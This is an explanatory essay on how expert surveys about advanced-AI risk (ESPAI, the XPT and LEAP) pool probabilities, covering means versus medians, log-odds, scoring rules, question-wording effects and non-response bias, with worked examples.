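# Combining expert forecasts about advanced AI: pooling rules, shared evidence and extremizing

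## What aggregation is for, and the surveys it is applied to

Forecast aggregation combines several people's predictions into one. It matters most for events with no past cases to count, such as advanced AI ending civilisation or automating every job. Anyone who wants a probability for such an event has to ask people for their judgment, and researchers have surveyed AI experts in this way since at least 2009. Each survey yields hundreds or thousands of differing probabilities, and the formula used to combine them is called a pooling rule. The result usually becomes the survey's headline estimate, the number the public knows it by.

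The choice of pooling rule can change the combined forecast a great deal. In the October 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely they thought it that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 people who answered. Both figures are correct, so the same answers can support a headline of either one in twenty or about one in six.

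The gap between the mean and the median comes from the upper half of the answers. Half the respondents gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% for the overall mean to reach 16.2%. If one respondent had written 90% instead of 10%, the mean would have risen by 0.06 percentage points and the median would not have changed. The press used the median, and according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of early January 2024 all reported, in varying words, that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

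### Two jobs for one number

A sentence such as "researchers think there is a 5% chance" can describe what a group of people believe, or it can serve as an estimate of how likely the event is. Readers and some writers easily treat the first as if it were the second.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives a reason for each use. The first is that many people had assumed that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, and the answers refute this. The second is that policy already rests on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. The first reason holds even if every answer is a poor forecast, but the second requires the answers to carry some information about what will happen, which a survey of opinion cannot establish by itself. AI Impacts concedes much of this and advises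 readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

A single number may not be the best summary when the aim is to describe what respondents believe. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full account of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also report that 47% of those who answered the headline question put the chance at 10% or more. Readers who want to know whether concern is a fringe view learn more from that figure than from either average.

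Aggregation can summarize what experts believe or estimate what is true, and a rule that suits one purpose can fail at the other. Suppose two doctors have each run a different test on a patient, and each puts the chance of a certain disease at 80%. Reporting 80% describes their opinions accurately, but it may be too low as an estimate, because each doctor has evidence that the other lacks, and the two results together could justify more confidence than either alone. Adjusting a pooled number for this is called extremizing. Conversely, giving nearly all the weight to three survey respondents with excellent forecasting records could improve the estimate, but the result would barely reflect what the other respondents believe.

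Weights chosen to describe a group's views also do not reflect how well its members forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives less weight to the kinds of people who were more likely to accept its invitation. This correction is sensible if the aim is to report the views of everyone on the invitation list.

LEAP also includes a case where the two jobs were mixed up. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked panelists to forecast whether the average panelist in 2030 will describe AI progress up to then as slow, moderate or rapid. Its summary reports that the average expert sees a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario. A reader commenting on the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, disputed that summary. The objection has merit, because the question is about future opinion.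 A panelist could be confident that rapid progress is coming and still doubt that other panelists will call it rapid.

### Odds, log-odds and scores

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), so a probability of 5% gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −2.94 for a probability of 5%. Log-odds are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and unlike probabilities they have no lower or upper limit. They matter for pooling because they stretch the ends of the probability scale. Halving a probability from 50% to 25% moves the log-odds by 1.10, and halving it from 1% to 0.5%, a change of only half a percentage point, still moves them by 0.70.

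Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 5% probability to each of a hundred events and about five of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at 5%. But a calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as their forecast every day will be calibrated, but the forecast won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

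The Brier score captures more of what a user wants. For a yes-or-no event it is (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. A person who believes 5% and says 5% has an expected score of 0.0475. Saying 1% instead raises it to 0.0491, and saying 10% raises it to 0.0500. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and survey organisers use such rules to decide who gets a prize.

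Murphy and colleagues pool the experts' forecasts by averaging their full distributions, to show both how much the experts disagree and how unsure each of them is. They warn that this is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, and cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging well-calibrated forecasts this way produces a miscalibrated one. So a pooled distribution can represent a group's beliefs faithfully and still be a flawed estimate, even when every member is calibrated.

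For ordinary questions, an analyst could try several pooling rules and keep the one with the best Brier score. This does not work for extinction, because if it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it does not, the forecasters' scores will barely differ. Suppose two people give 5% and 0.5% to extinction by some date, and the date passes safely. Their Brier scores differ by about 0.0025, which is what a forecaster would gain by saying 49.75% instead of 50% for an everyday event that does not happen. Assessing calibration also requires many comparable cases, and extinction provides at most one.

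ESPAI's headline question has no deadline, so it can never be resolved as "no". A variant sets a limit of 100 years, but a "no" could then be confirmed only after a century, too late to help a government deciding something now.

Researchers have tried two substitutes. One is to see who forecasts well on questions that resolve soon, and to trust those people more on distant ones. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held in 2022, allows a first test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes when the organisers analysed the results. The correlations between accuracy on those 38 and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With so few questions, all of them short-run, the test is weak, and a link may still appear when the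 next group resolves in 2030. For now, short-run accuracy gives little help in deciding whose extinction forecast to believe.

The other substitute is reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-run questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes it as a method that challenges top forecasters to predict each other's judgments. Its great advantage is that the organisers can compute the score immediately. But it directly measures only skill at predicting other forecasters' opinions, so a forecaster who shares a mistake with the whole reference group will still score well. Nobody has the data to test whether that skill carries over to predicting events a century away.

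### ESPAI, the XPT and LEAP

Since outcomes cannot show which pooled number is best, much depends on how the surveys obtained their answers. The three surveys that supply most of the numbers in this field did so in quite different ways.

AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The survey closed on 24 October 2023 with 2,778 responses, 15% of the working addresses. After a small pilot showed that money raised the response rate, the organisers offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, regardless of accuracy. Respondents opened a private link and spent about 15 minutes on the questions. The survey had no stage for comparing answers or arguments,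 but the invitation linked to results from earlier rounds, so respondents could see some of one another's views. The software gave each person a random subset of the questions, so only 1,321 people answered the headline question. The rest of those who reached that point saw one of two variants.

The XPT had far fewer participants and asked much more of each. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments; most of these had finished in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, was aimed at people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It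 advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants worked alone at first and then in teams, where they read each other's reasoning and tried to change each other's minds, with prizes for good written rationales. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. XPT participants had thus considered opposing arguments, but their forecasts are less independent of one another than ESPAI answers, because teammates had read the same arguments.

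LEAP, which began in June 2025, falls between these designs. The Forecasting Research Institute invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy organisations. In the first three monthly waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of participation and superforecasters $1,000, with further prizes for accurate forecasts and good rationales. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute reports the results, but they do not debate in teams as the XPT's participants did. The panel can also follow the same people over time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters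 completed both the first wave and the eighth, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The accuracy prizes can reward only forecasts whose outcomes become known while the project is still paying participants.

### Ten invented answers

Real survey data are too bulky for checking each step of a calculation by hand. A small invented panel is easier to follow. Suppose ten respondents answer a question about whether advanced AI will cause human extinction by a stated date, and give these probabilities:

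| Respondent | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| B | 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −5.29 |
| C | 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| D | 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |
| E | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| F | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| G | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| H | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| I | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| J | 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

The list has roughly the shape of the ESPAI answers, with most people low and a few very high. Four of the ten give 10% or more, compared with 47% of respondents in the real survey. A (0.1%) and B (0.5%) are only 0.4 percentage points apart, while H (20%) and I (50%) are 30 points apart. In log-odds, however, A and B are further apart than H and I, with a difference of 1.61 compared with 1.39. Changing A's answer from 0.1% to 0.5% would therefore barely change the result of a pooling rule that works on probabilities, but it would shift the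 pooled log-odds more than changing H's answer from 20% to 50%.

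## Check how the question was worded

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its subject. Pooling cannot remove it, because averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, while a question's wording tends to push everyone's answers in the same direction. Suppose a different format had halved the odds that each of the ten invented respondents gave. Their median would fall from 5% to 2.6% and their mean from 18.4% to 13.8%. Asking a thousand more people in the same format would make these figures more precise, but it would not reveal that another format gives different ones.

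The best way to find a framing effect is to give different wordings to randomly assigned groups. The groups should hold much the same views, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the questions. Before pooling a survey, an analyst should look for split samples like this and check what differed between the versions. If two things changed at once, the analyst can't tell which produced the gap.

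Some changes in wording make no difference to the answers. In 2023 the organisers of ESPAI asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and showed half of them an extra example of such research, about bias in AI systems. Grace and colleagues found that the example did not affect the results. Wording mattered much more in the questions about dates.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

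ESPAI asks about dates in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take for an event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. The organisers randomly assigned half the respondents to each format for the whole survey.

One of these questions was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The two formats together drew 1,714 usable answers. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away (2040, counting from 2023), and those who named probabilities put it 34 years away (2057). The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, so using only one format would have given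 a date seven years earlier or ten years later.

The gap also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting, which *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years, the longest interval the survey used for HLMI. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance by that year or earlier.

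The effect of the format varies too much to correct for with a fixed rule, such as doubling every date from the fixed-probabilities group. When the survey asked about the automation of all occupations, the two groups gave similar answers. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group expected a 10% chance in 40 years, and the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave 10% for 50 years. There is also no neutral format to correct towards. A list of intervals running up to 50 years may suggest to people that the event is decades away. An empty box for the number of years avoids that suggestion, but this does not make it more accurate.

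Some of the noise came from people misreading the question. The organisers discarded 555 answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell as the dates got later, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. They discarded another 117 answers from people who had apparently made their three probabilities add up to 100.

Question wording affects comparisons over time much less than it affects the dates themselves. The fixed-years format gave later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so its effect largely cancels when a survey repeats the same mix of questions. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. That shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two formats in 2023, but it is good evidence that opinion had changed.

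### Tasks and occupations

A second experiment produced a much larger gap. A separate group of 774 respondents answered about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both HLMI and FAOL, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

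The order of the two dates is hard to defend. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. So FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or only a little later. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They call it a framing effect to the extent that the two names refer to the same event, but add that respondents may see the two as less closely connected.

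The HLMI and FAOL questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

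The preamble probably explains only a small part of the gap. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original analysis, the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the HLMI curve has already passed 50%. Suppose respondents saw the two events as identical, but only their FAOL answers allowed for wars and other disasters that might halt research. To lower the chance from 50% to 20%, they would need to think such a disruption at least 60% likely by 2051, even if they assumed it would rule out automation completely, and few people are that pessimistic.

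The order of the questions seems a better explanation. People who have just picked the hardest job to automate will have that job in mind as they estimate when all jobs will be automated, whereas people asked about "every task" are more likely to answer from a general impression. This is a guess, because the organisers never varied the order on its own. They could test it by giving the same warm-up questions to a random half of the people who answer about HLMI.

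ESPAI respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, and Grace and colleagues projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This gives some reason to trust the HLMI answers more, though the projection assumes steady progress and concerns one field at a time.

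### Four questions about the worst outcomes

ESPAI's headline figure of 5% comes from one of three similar questions, which respondents received at random. All three ask for the probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The stated cause is "future AI advances" in the first version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the second. The third repeats the first and adds "within the next 100 years".

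Nearly every respondent also answered a fourth question, which came earlier. They had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes for its overall impact on humanity "in the long run", from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
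| AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | charted only | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | charted only | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" impact, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The 16.2% comes from Kestin and Soares. The main text of Grace and colleagues plots the means for the second and third questions but doesn't state them. The same paper describes the last column in one place as the share who gave "at least" 10% and in another as the share who gave more than 10%. The first description must be right, because if 51% of people had answered the second question with more than 10%, its median would be above 10%. The distinction matters because people favour round numbers. In the ten-respondent example, four people gave 10% or more but only three gave more than 10%.

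Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so answers to the second question should be no higher than answers to the first. Instead, their median was twice as high. The difference is smaller than this doubling suggests, because many answers sit at exactly 5% or 10%. Since 47% of people had already given 10% or more to the first question, only a few percent of respondents needed to answer differently for the median to move from 5% to 10%. With groups of this size, a gap of four percentage points in the last column would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, when the groups were much smaller, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

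The third question got lower answers than the first, as it should, because its deadline excludes everything that happens later. The two questions cover different events, so this is not a framing effect. AI Impacts supports its headline by reasoning that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance overall, so the median researcher puts the general risk at 5% or more. This is a sensible way to use several wordings without averaging them, but it assumes that researchers answer consistently, and their answers to the first two questions were not quite consistent.

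The choice between mean and median matters most for the fourth question. Its median is also 5%, but its mean is 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first question. The 1,321 people who answered the first question were a random subset of the whole sample, so a difference in who answered cannot explain the gap. The format may explain it, because someone who wants to give 60% to "extremely bad" has only 40% left for the other four outcomes, and seeing those outcomes listed may bring them to mind. The outcomes also do not match exactly, since a respondent could regard permanent disempowerment as bad without calling it extremely bad. The mean someone quotes therefore depends on which question they pick, and quoting only the median hides the difference.

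None of the four wordings covers literal extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability goes to everyone dying and how much to other outcomes of similar severity, which some respondents mentioned in their written comments. A headline that shortens the question to "extinction" misstates what respondents were asked.

### Percentages and one-in-X odds

The largest framing effect in this field comes from members of the public. Alongside the XPT, its organisers ran an online survey of 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. The organisers then surveyed the same pool of people again, but showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying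 from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could explain the change in answers. They also asked people who had already answered once, instead of randomly splitting a fresh sample. Being asked again, right after reading about lightning deaths, may have suggested to these people that their first answer was too high.

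A later variation makes the new numbers look less like considered estimates. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described it to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Karger suggests that these respondents may be badly calibrated, or may just mean that the risk is very low. If they just mean that the risk is very low, answers of 1 in 15 million and 5% both contain little more information than the words "very unlikely".

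Research on how people read numbers is consistent with this. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* notes that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage than as a frequency such as 1 in 20. Someone with a vague sense of slight danger would then need a lower probability to express it as a frequency. The same review suggests that frequencies may work better for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but warns that readers can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is larger.

 

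### Do experts who write 5% mean something smaller?

The public's answer went from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question format changed, so the 5% from AI researchers might be just as sensitive to wording. People rarely practise estimating the probability of unlikely events, and a request for a percentage may prompt them to think only of whole numbers between 0 and 100. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters, so the evidence about AI researchers is indirect.

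AI Impacts thinks the problem is unlikely to be big, for several reasons. A researcher whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. If 5% means less than 1%, it is also unclear what the many people who wrote 10% or 50% meant. The effect has appeared only once, and even if it is real, answers given after a list of rare events are not necessarily more reliable. Finally, respondents who have thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers, although they have had more time to compare the risk with other rare events.

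The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates did arrive at 5%, and then the same pool of people gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The last is also doubtful, because people who already find the risk alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so the thinking may not be what raised their numbers. The argument from the whole distribution is stronger. Nearly half of ESPAI's respondents gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant "almost impossible". Grace and colleagues point out that researchers' quantitative training should help too, though nobody has measured by how much.

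AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might be better written as tiny fractions of a percent, but says this would not change the median and would barely change the mean. That is correct, but some other pooling rules are more sensitive to such changes. Suppose respondent A in the invented panel wrote 0.1% but meant one in a million. Correcting the answer leaves the median at 5% and lowers the mean by 0.01 percentage points, but it lowers the average based on log-odds from 5.8% to 3.0%. Analysts who plan to average log-odds need to know whether the answer format let people express very small probabilities.

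A better experiment would randomly assign experts to answer in percentages or one-in-X odds, and separately to see a list of examples or none. Comparing the four groups would show the effect of each change by itself. The examples should include both common and rare events, so that the list does not hint at the right answer. Karger suggests starting with questions that have known answers, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike, to see which format brings people closest to the correct figure.

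### A share of panelists is not a probability

The problem with LEAP's question about the pace of AI progress was how the organisers reported the answers. Panelists read three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The organisers then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress".

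The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. A forum post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. By 2 December the institute had corrected the report and the announcement. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will pick the rapid scenario.

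A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Let p be the chance that the rapid scenario fits best, a the share of panelists who will choose it if it does, and b the share who will choose it anyway if it does not. The share to expect is then pa + (1 − p)b. Three imaginary panelists could all answer 23%:

| | Chance that "rapid" fits best (p) | Share choosing it if so (a) | Share choosing it if not (b) | Expected share |
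|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Panelist 2 | 25% | 80% | 4% | 23% |
| Panelist 3 | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Their views about AI differ by a factor of eight, but their answers don't show this at all. The expected share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the panel will be unanimous and correct. LEAP did not ask for a and b, so nobody can work out from the published 23% what experts believe about AI. Some panelists may also have given the most likely share (4% for panelist 2) instead of the average over possible futures.

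One of the report's authors, replying to the post, explained that the question was about the panel's verdict so that the institute could score the predictions in 2030 and reward accuracy even though the underlying question has no objective answer. Asking for the probability as well would have kept that advantage and added only one question.

The post's original complaint was that the scenarios included no option for less progress than the slow one. A reader who sees that scenario labelled "slow" may take it as the least that could happen. The report's author answered that "best matching" covers futures outside the range, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. With only one version of the question, neither side can show how much the labels affected the answers. The author added that LEAP is running its own tests of framing.

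### Report the wordings separately, or pool them

An analyst who finds a framing effect can handle it in two ways. The first is to report each wording's result separately, so that readers can see what people were asked and how much the answer depends on the question. The drawback is that the report has no single headline figure, so others will choose one. ESPAI's paper gives its two dates equal prominence, but Adamczewski found that people have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the later FAOL date. Most readers have therefore seen only the earlier date.

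The other way is to pool the wordings with equal weight, as Adamczewski does in merging the HLMI and FAOL answers into one curve. This stops anyone from selecting the more convenient result. To give each wording equal weight, the analyst should pool the answers within each wording first and then combine the results. Pooling all the answers at once would give the HLMI wording 69% of the weight, because more people received it. Pooling the wordings hides the gap between them, which may be the most informative thing about the data. It also assumes that the truth lies somewhere between the wordings, and the only support for that is the lack of a reason to prefer either.

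Pooling is easiest to justify when the wordings clearly describe the same event, as in ESPAI's fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats. It makes little sense when the events differ, so answers to the question with a 100-year limit should not be pooled with answers to the one without. HLMI and FAOL fall between these two cases. For them, it is safest to give both dates in the same sentence and add a pooled date only if someone needs one.

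When two estimates differ as much as those in the XPT's public survey, an equally weighted average depends heavily on the pooling rule. Averaging the two medians, 5% and 1 in 15 million, gives 2.5%, but averaging their log-odds gives about 1 in 17,000. A report on such data should print both medians next to the questions that produced them. It can also give each figure as a percentage and as a frequency, since *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends using more than one format so that the choice of format doesn't sway the reader.

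## Check who answered and how far they disagree

A headline estimate summarizes the views of the people who answered, and different groups give very different numbers. The table compares five groups. Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting platforms. The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work.

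| Group | Year | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| ESPAI respondents | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 5% |
| Samotsvety forecasters | 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over, assuming no earlier catastrophe | 2100 | 25% |
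| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The Samotsvety figure is a pooled one and the others are medians. The summit's mean was 34%.

The highest estimates are 66 times the lowest, but only the first two rows are answers to the same question. The summit's question did not mention AI, so its 25% also covers pandemics and nuclear war. That figure includes disempowerment as well as extinction, and one attendee put extinction alone below 10%. XPT participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the summit's attendees answered more than three years later, in February 2026.

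XPT participants also forecast a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which gives some idea of how much the choice of event matters. For this event by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the AI experts' was 12%. These are 5.6 and 4 times the groups' medians for extinction, while the experts' median for extinction was 8 times the superforecasters'. The gap between the groups also depends on the deadline. The experts' median for extinction was about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and 37 times for 2050.

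Skilled forecasters can disagree widely. Samotsvety members took three of the top four places on the forecasting platform INFER, and no superforecaster finished above them. Yet their 25% estimate for an AI takeover is far above the XPT superforecasters' estimate for extinction in the same year. A takeover need not kill everyone, but even if only one in four did, the Samotsvety figure would imply about a 6% chance of extinction, 16 times the superforecasters' estimate. The eleven Samotsvety members also disagreed among themselves, with answers from 3% to 91.5%.

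Part of the difference may come from who joined. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections, which brought in more people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good and treats AI as a major threat. The five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining Samotsvety gave a pooled estimate of 14%. Similarly, 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The summit is a more extreme case because people who think the risk is tiny rarely choose careers in reducing it.

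### People who do not answer

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who were invited and did not. If a share r of the invited people respond, the average view of everyone invited is

r × (respondents' average) + (1 − r) × (non-respondents' average).

The respondents' average is therefore off by (1 − r) times the difference between the two groups' averages. A lower response rate makes this error larger, unless the groups hold the same views, in which case there is no error. ESPAI's response rate was 15%, and the mean answer to its headline question was 16.2%. If the other 85% would have averaged 8%, the mean for everyone invited would have been 9.2%.

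The median can move as well. Suppose that in the ten-respondent example, people who would give 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. Counting the four highest answers at half weight corrects for this and lowers the mean from 18.4% to 12.3% and the median from 5% to 3.5%.

Analysts cannot see the missing answers, so they need indirect evidence. They can compare respondents with non-respondents on facts known about both, such as sex, country or employer. They can also compare people who replied at once with those who needed several reminders, since the late repliers may resemble the people who never replied.

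LEAP's organisers found large differences between the experts who responded and those who were invited. Murphy and colleagues report that 28% of expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, so people with such ties were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as people without them. The definition of a tie was broad and included anyone working on AI safety. Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees.

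The organisers corrected for this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling that adjusts people's weights until the sample matches the invitation list on each trait. This lowered the effective altruism share to 12% and did not meaningfully change the results. That is reassuring for LEAP, but most of its early questions were about topics such as electricity use and self-driving taxis, and people inside and outside the movement may differ much more about extinction. Raking also assumes that, within each category, people who responded think like those who did not.

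### Does ESPAI over-represent worried researchers?

Critics of ESPAI argue that worried people were more likely to take part. Scientific American interviewed several critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because many seemed to take an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally does not answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. Other critics point out that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism.

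AI Impacts replies that the invitation gave worried people little reason to take part, because it described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The invitation linked to earlier surveys and named the organisers' affiliations, but response rates were similar when the organisers used different logos and affiliations. Few people left after seeing the questions, since 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%.

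ESPAI's response rate was not unusual either. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. ESPAI therefore did well for its size, but nonresponse could still bias its results as much as it does in a typical survey.

The organisers also looked up details about many non-respondents. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would lower the headline figure. On Mitchell's point about junior researchers, Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability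 people gave to extremely bad outcomes.

The strongest evidence comes from people who had hardly considered the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" are unlikely to have filled in the survey because of the risk, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the full sample.

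A rough calculation supports this conclusion. When asked to assume human-level AI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome. Only 10.3% of respondents described the social impacts of such machines as a particular interest. Even if everyone in that group gave 5% or more, removing them all would still leave about 53% of the remaining respondents giving at least 5%, so a small group of committed activists cannot have produced the median.

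A mild bias across the whole field in who responded is harder to rule out. If people who would give 5% or more were only 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true median for that question would be below 5%. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, as Dietterich apparently did. If all of them would have given less than 5%, including their answers would by itself be just enough to bring the median below 5%. That is unlikely, because extinction did not come up until the third page and many of them had probably left by then. A modest bias could therefore turn 5% into 3% or 4%, but only a very large one could bring it close to zero.

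The result from people who had thought little about the subject makes the 5% more credible as a description of what AI researchers believe. But it weakens the case for using 5% as an estimate of the risk, because such people made up much of the sample. Dietterich similarly objected that most respondents were probably not carrying out a careful risk analysis.

Mitchell also pointed out that the invitation list left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who published only at those conferences were not invited, and a higher response rate would not fix that. The answers barely changed when AI Impacts widened its list from two venues to six in 2023, but all six cover general AI research. ESPAI's results can represent authors at those venues, but a headline attributing them to "AI experts" is too broad.

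### A precise average of very different answers

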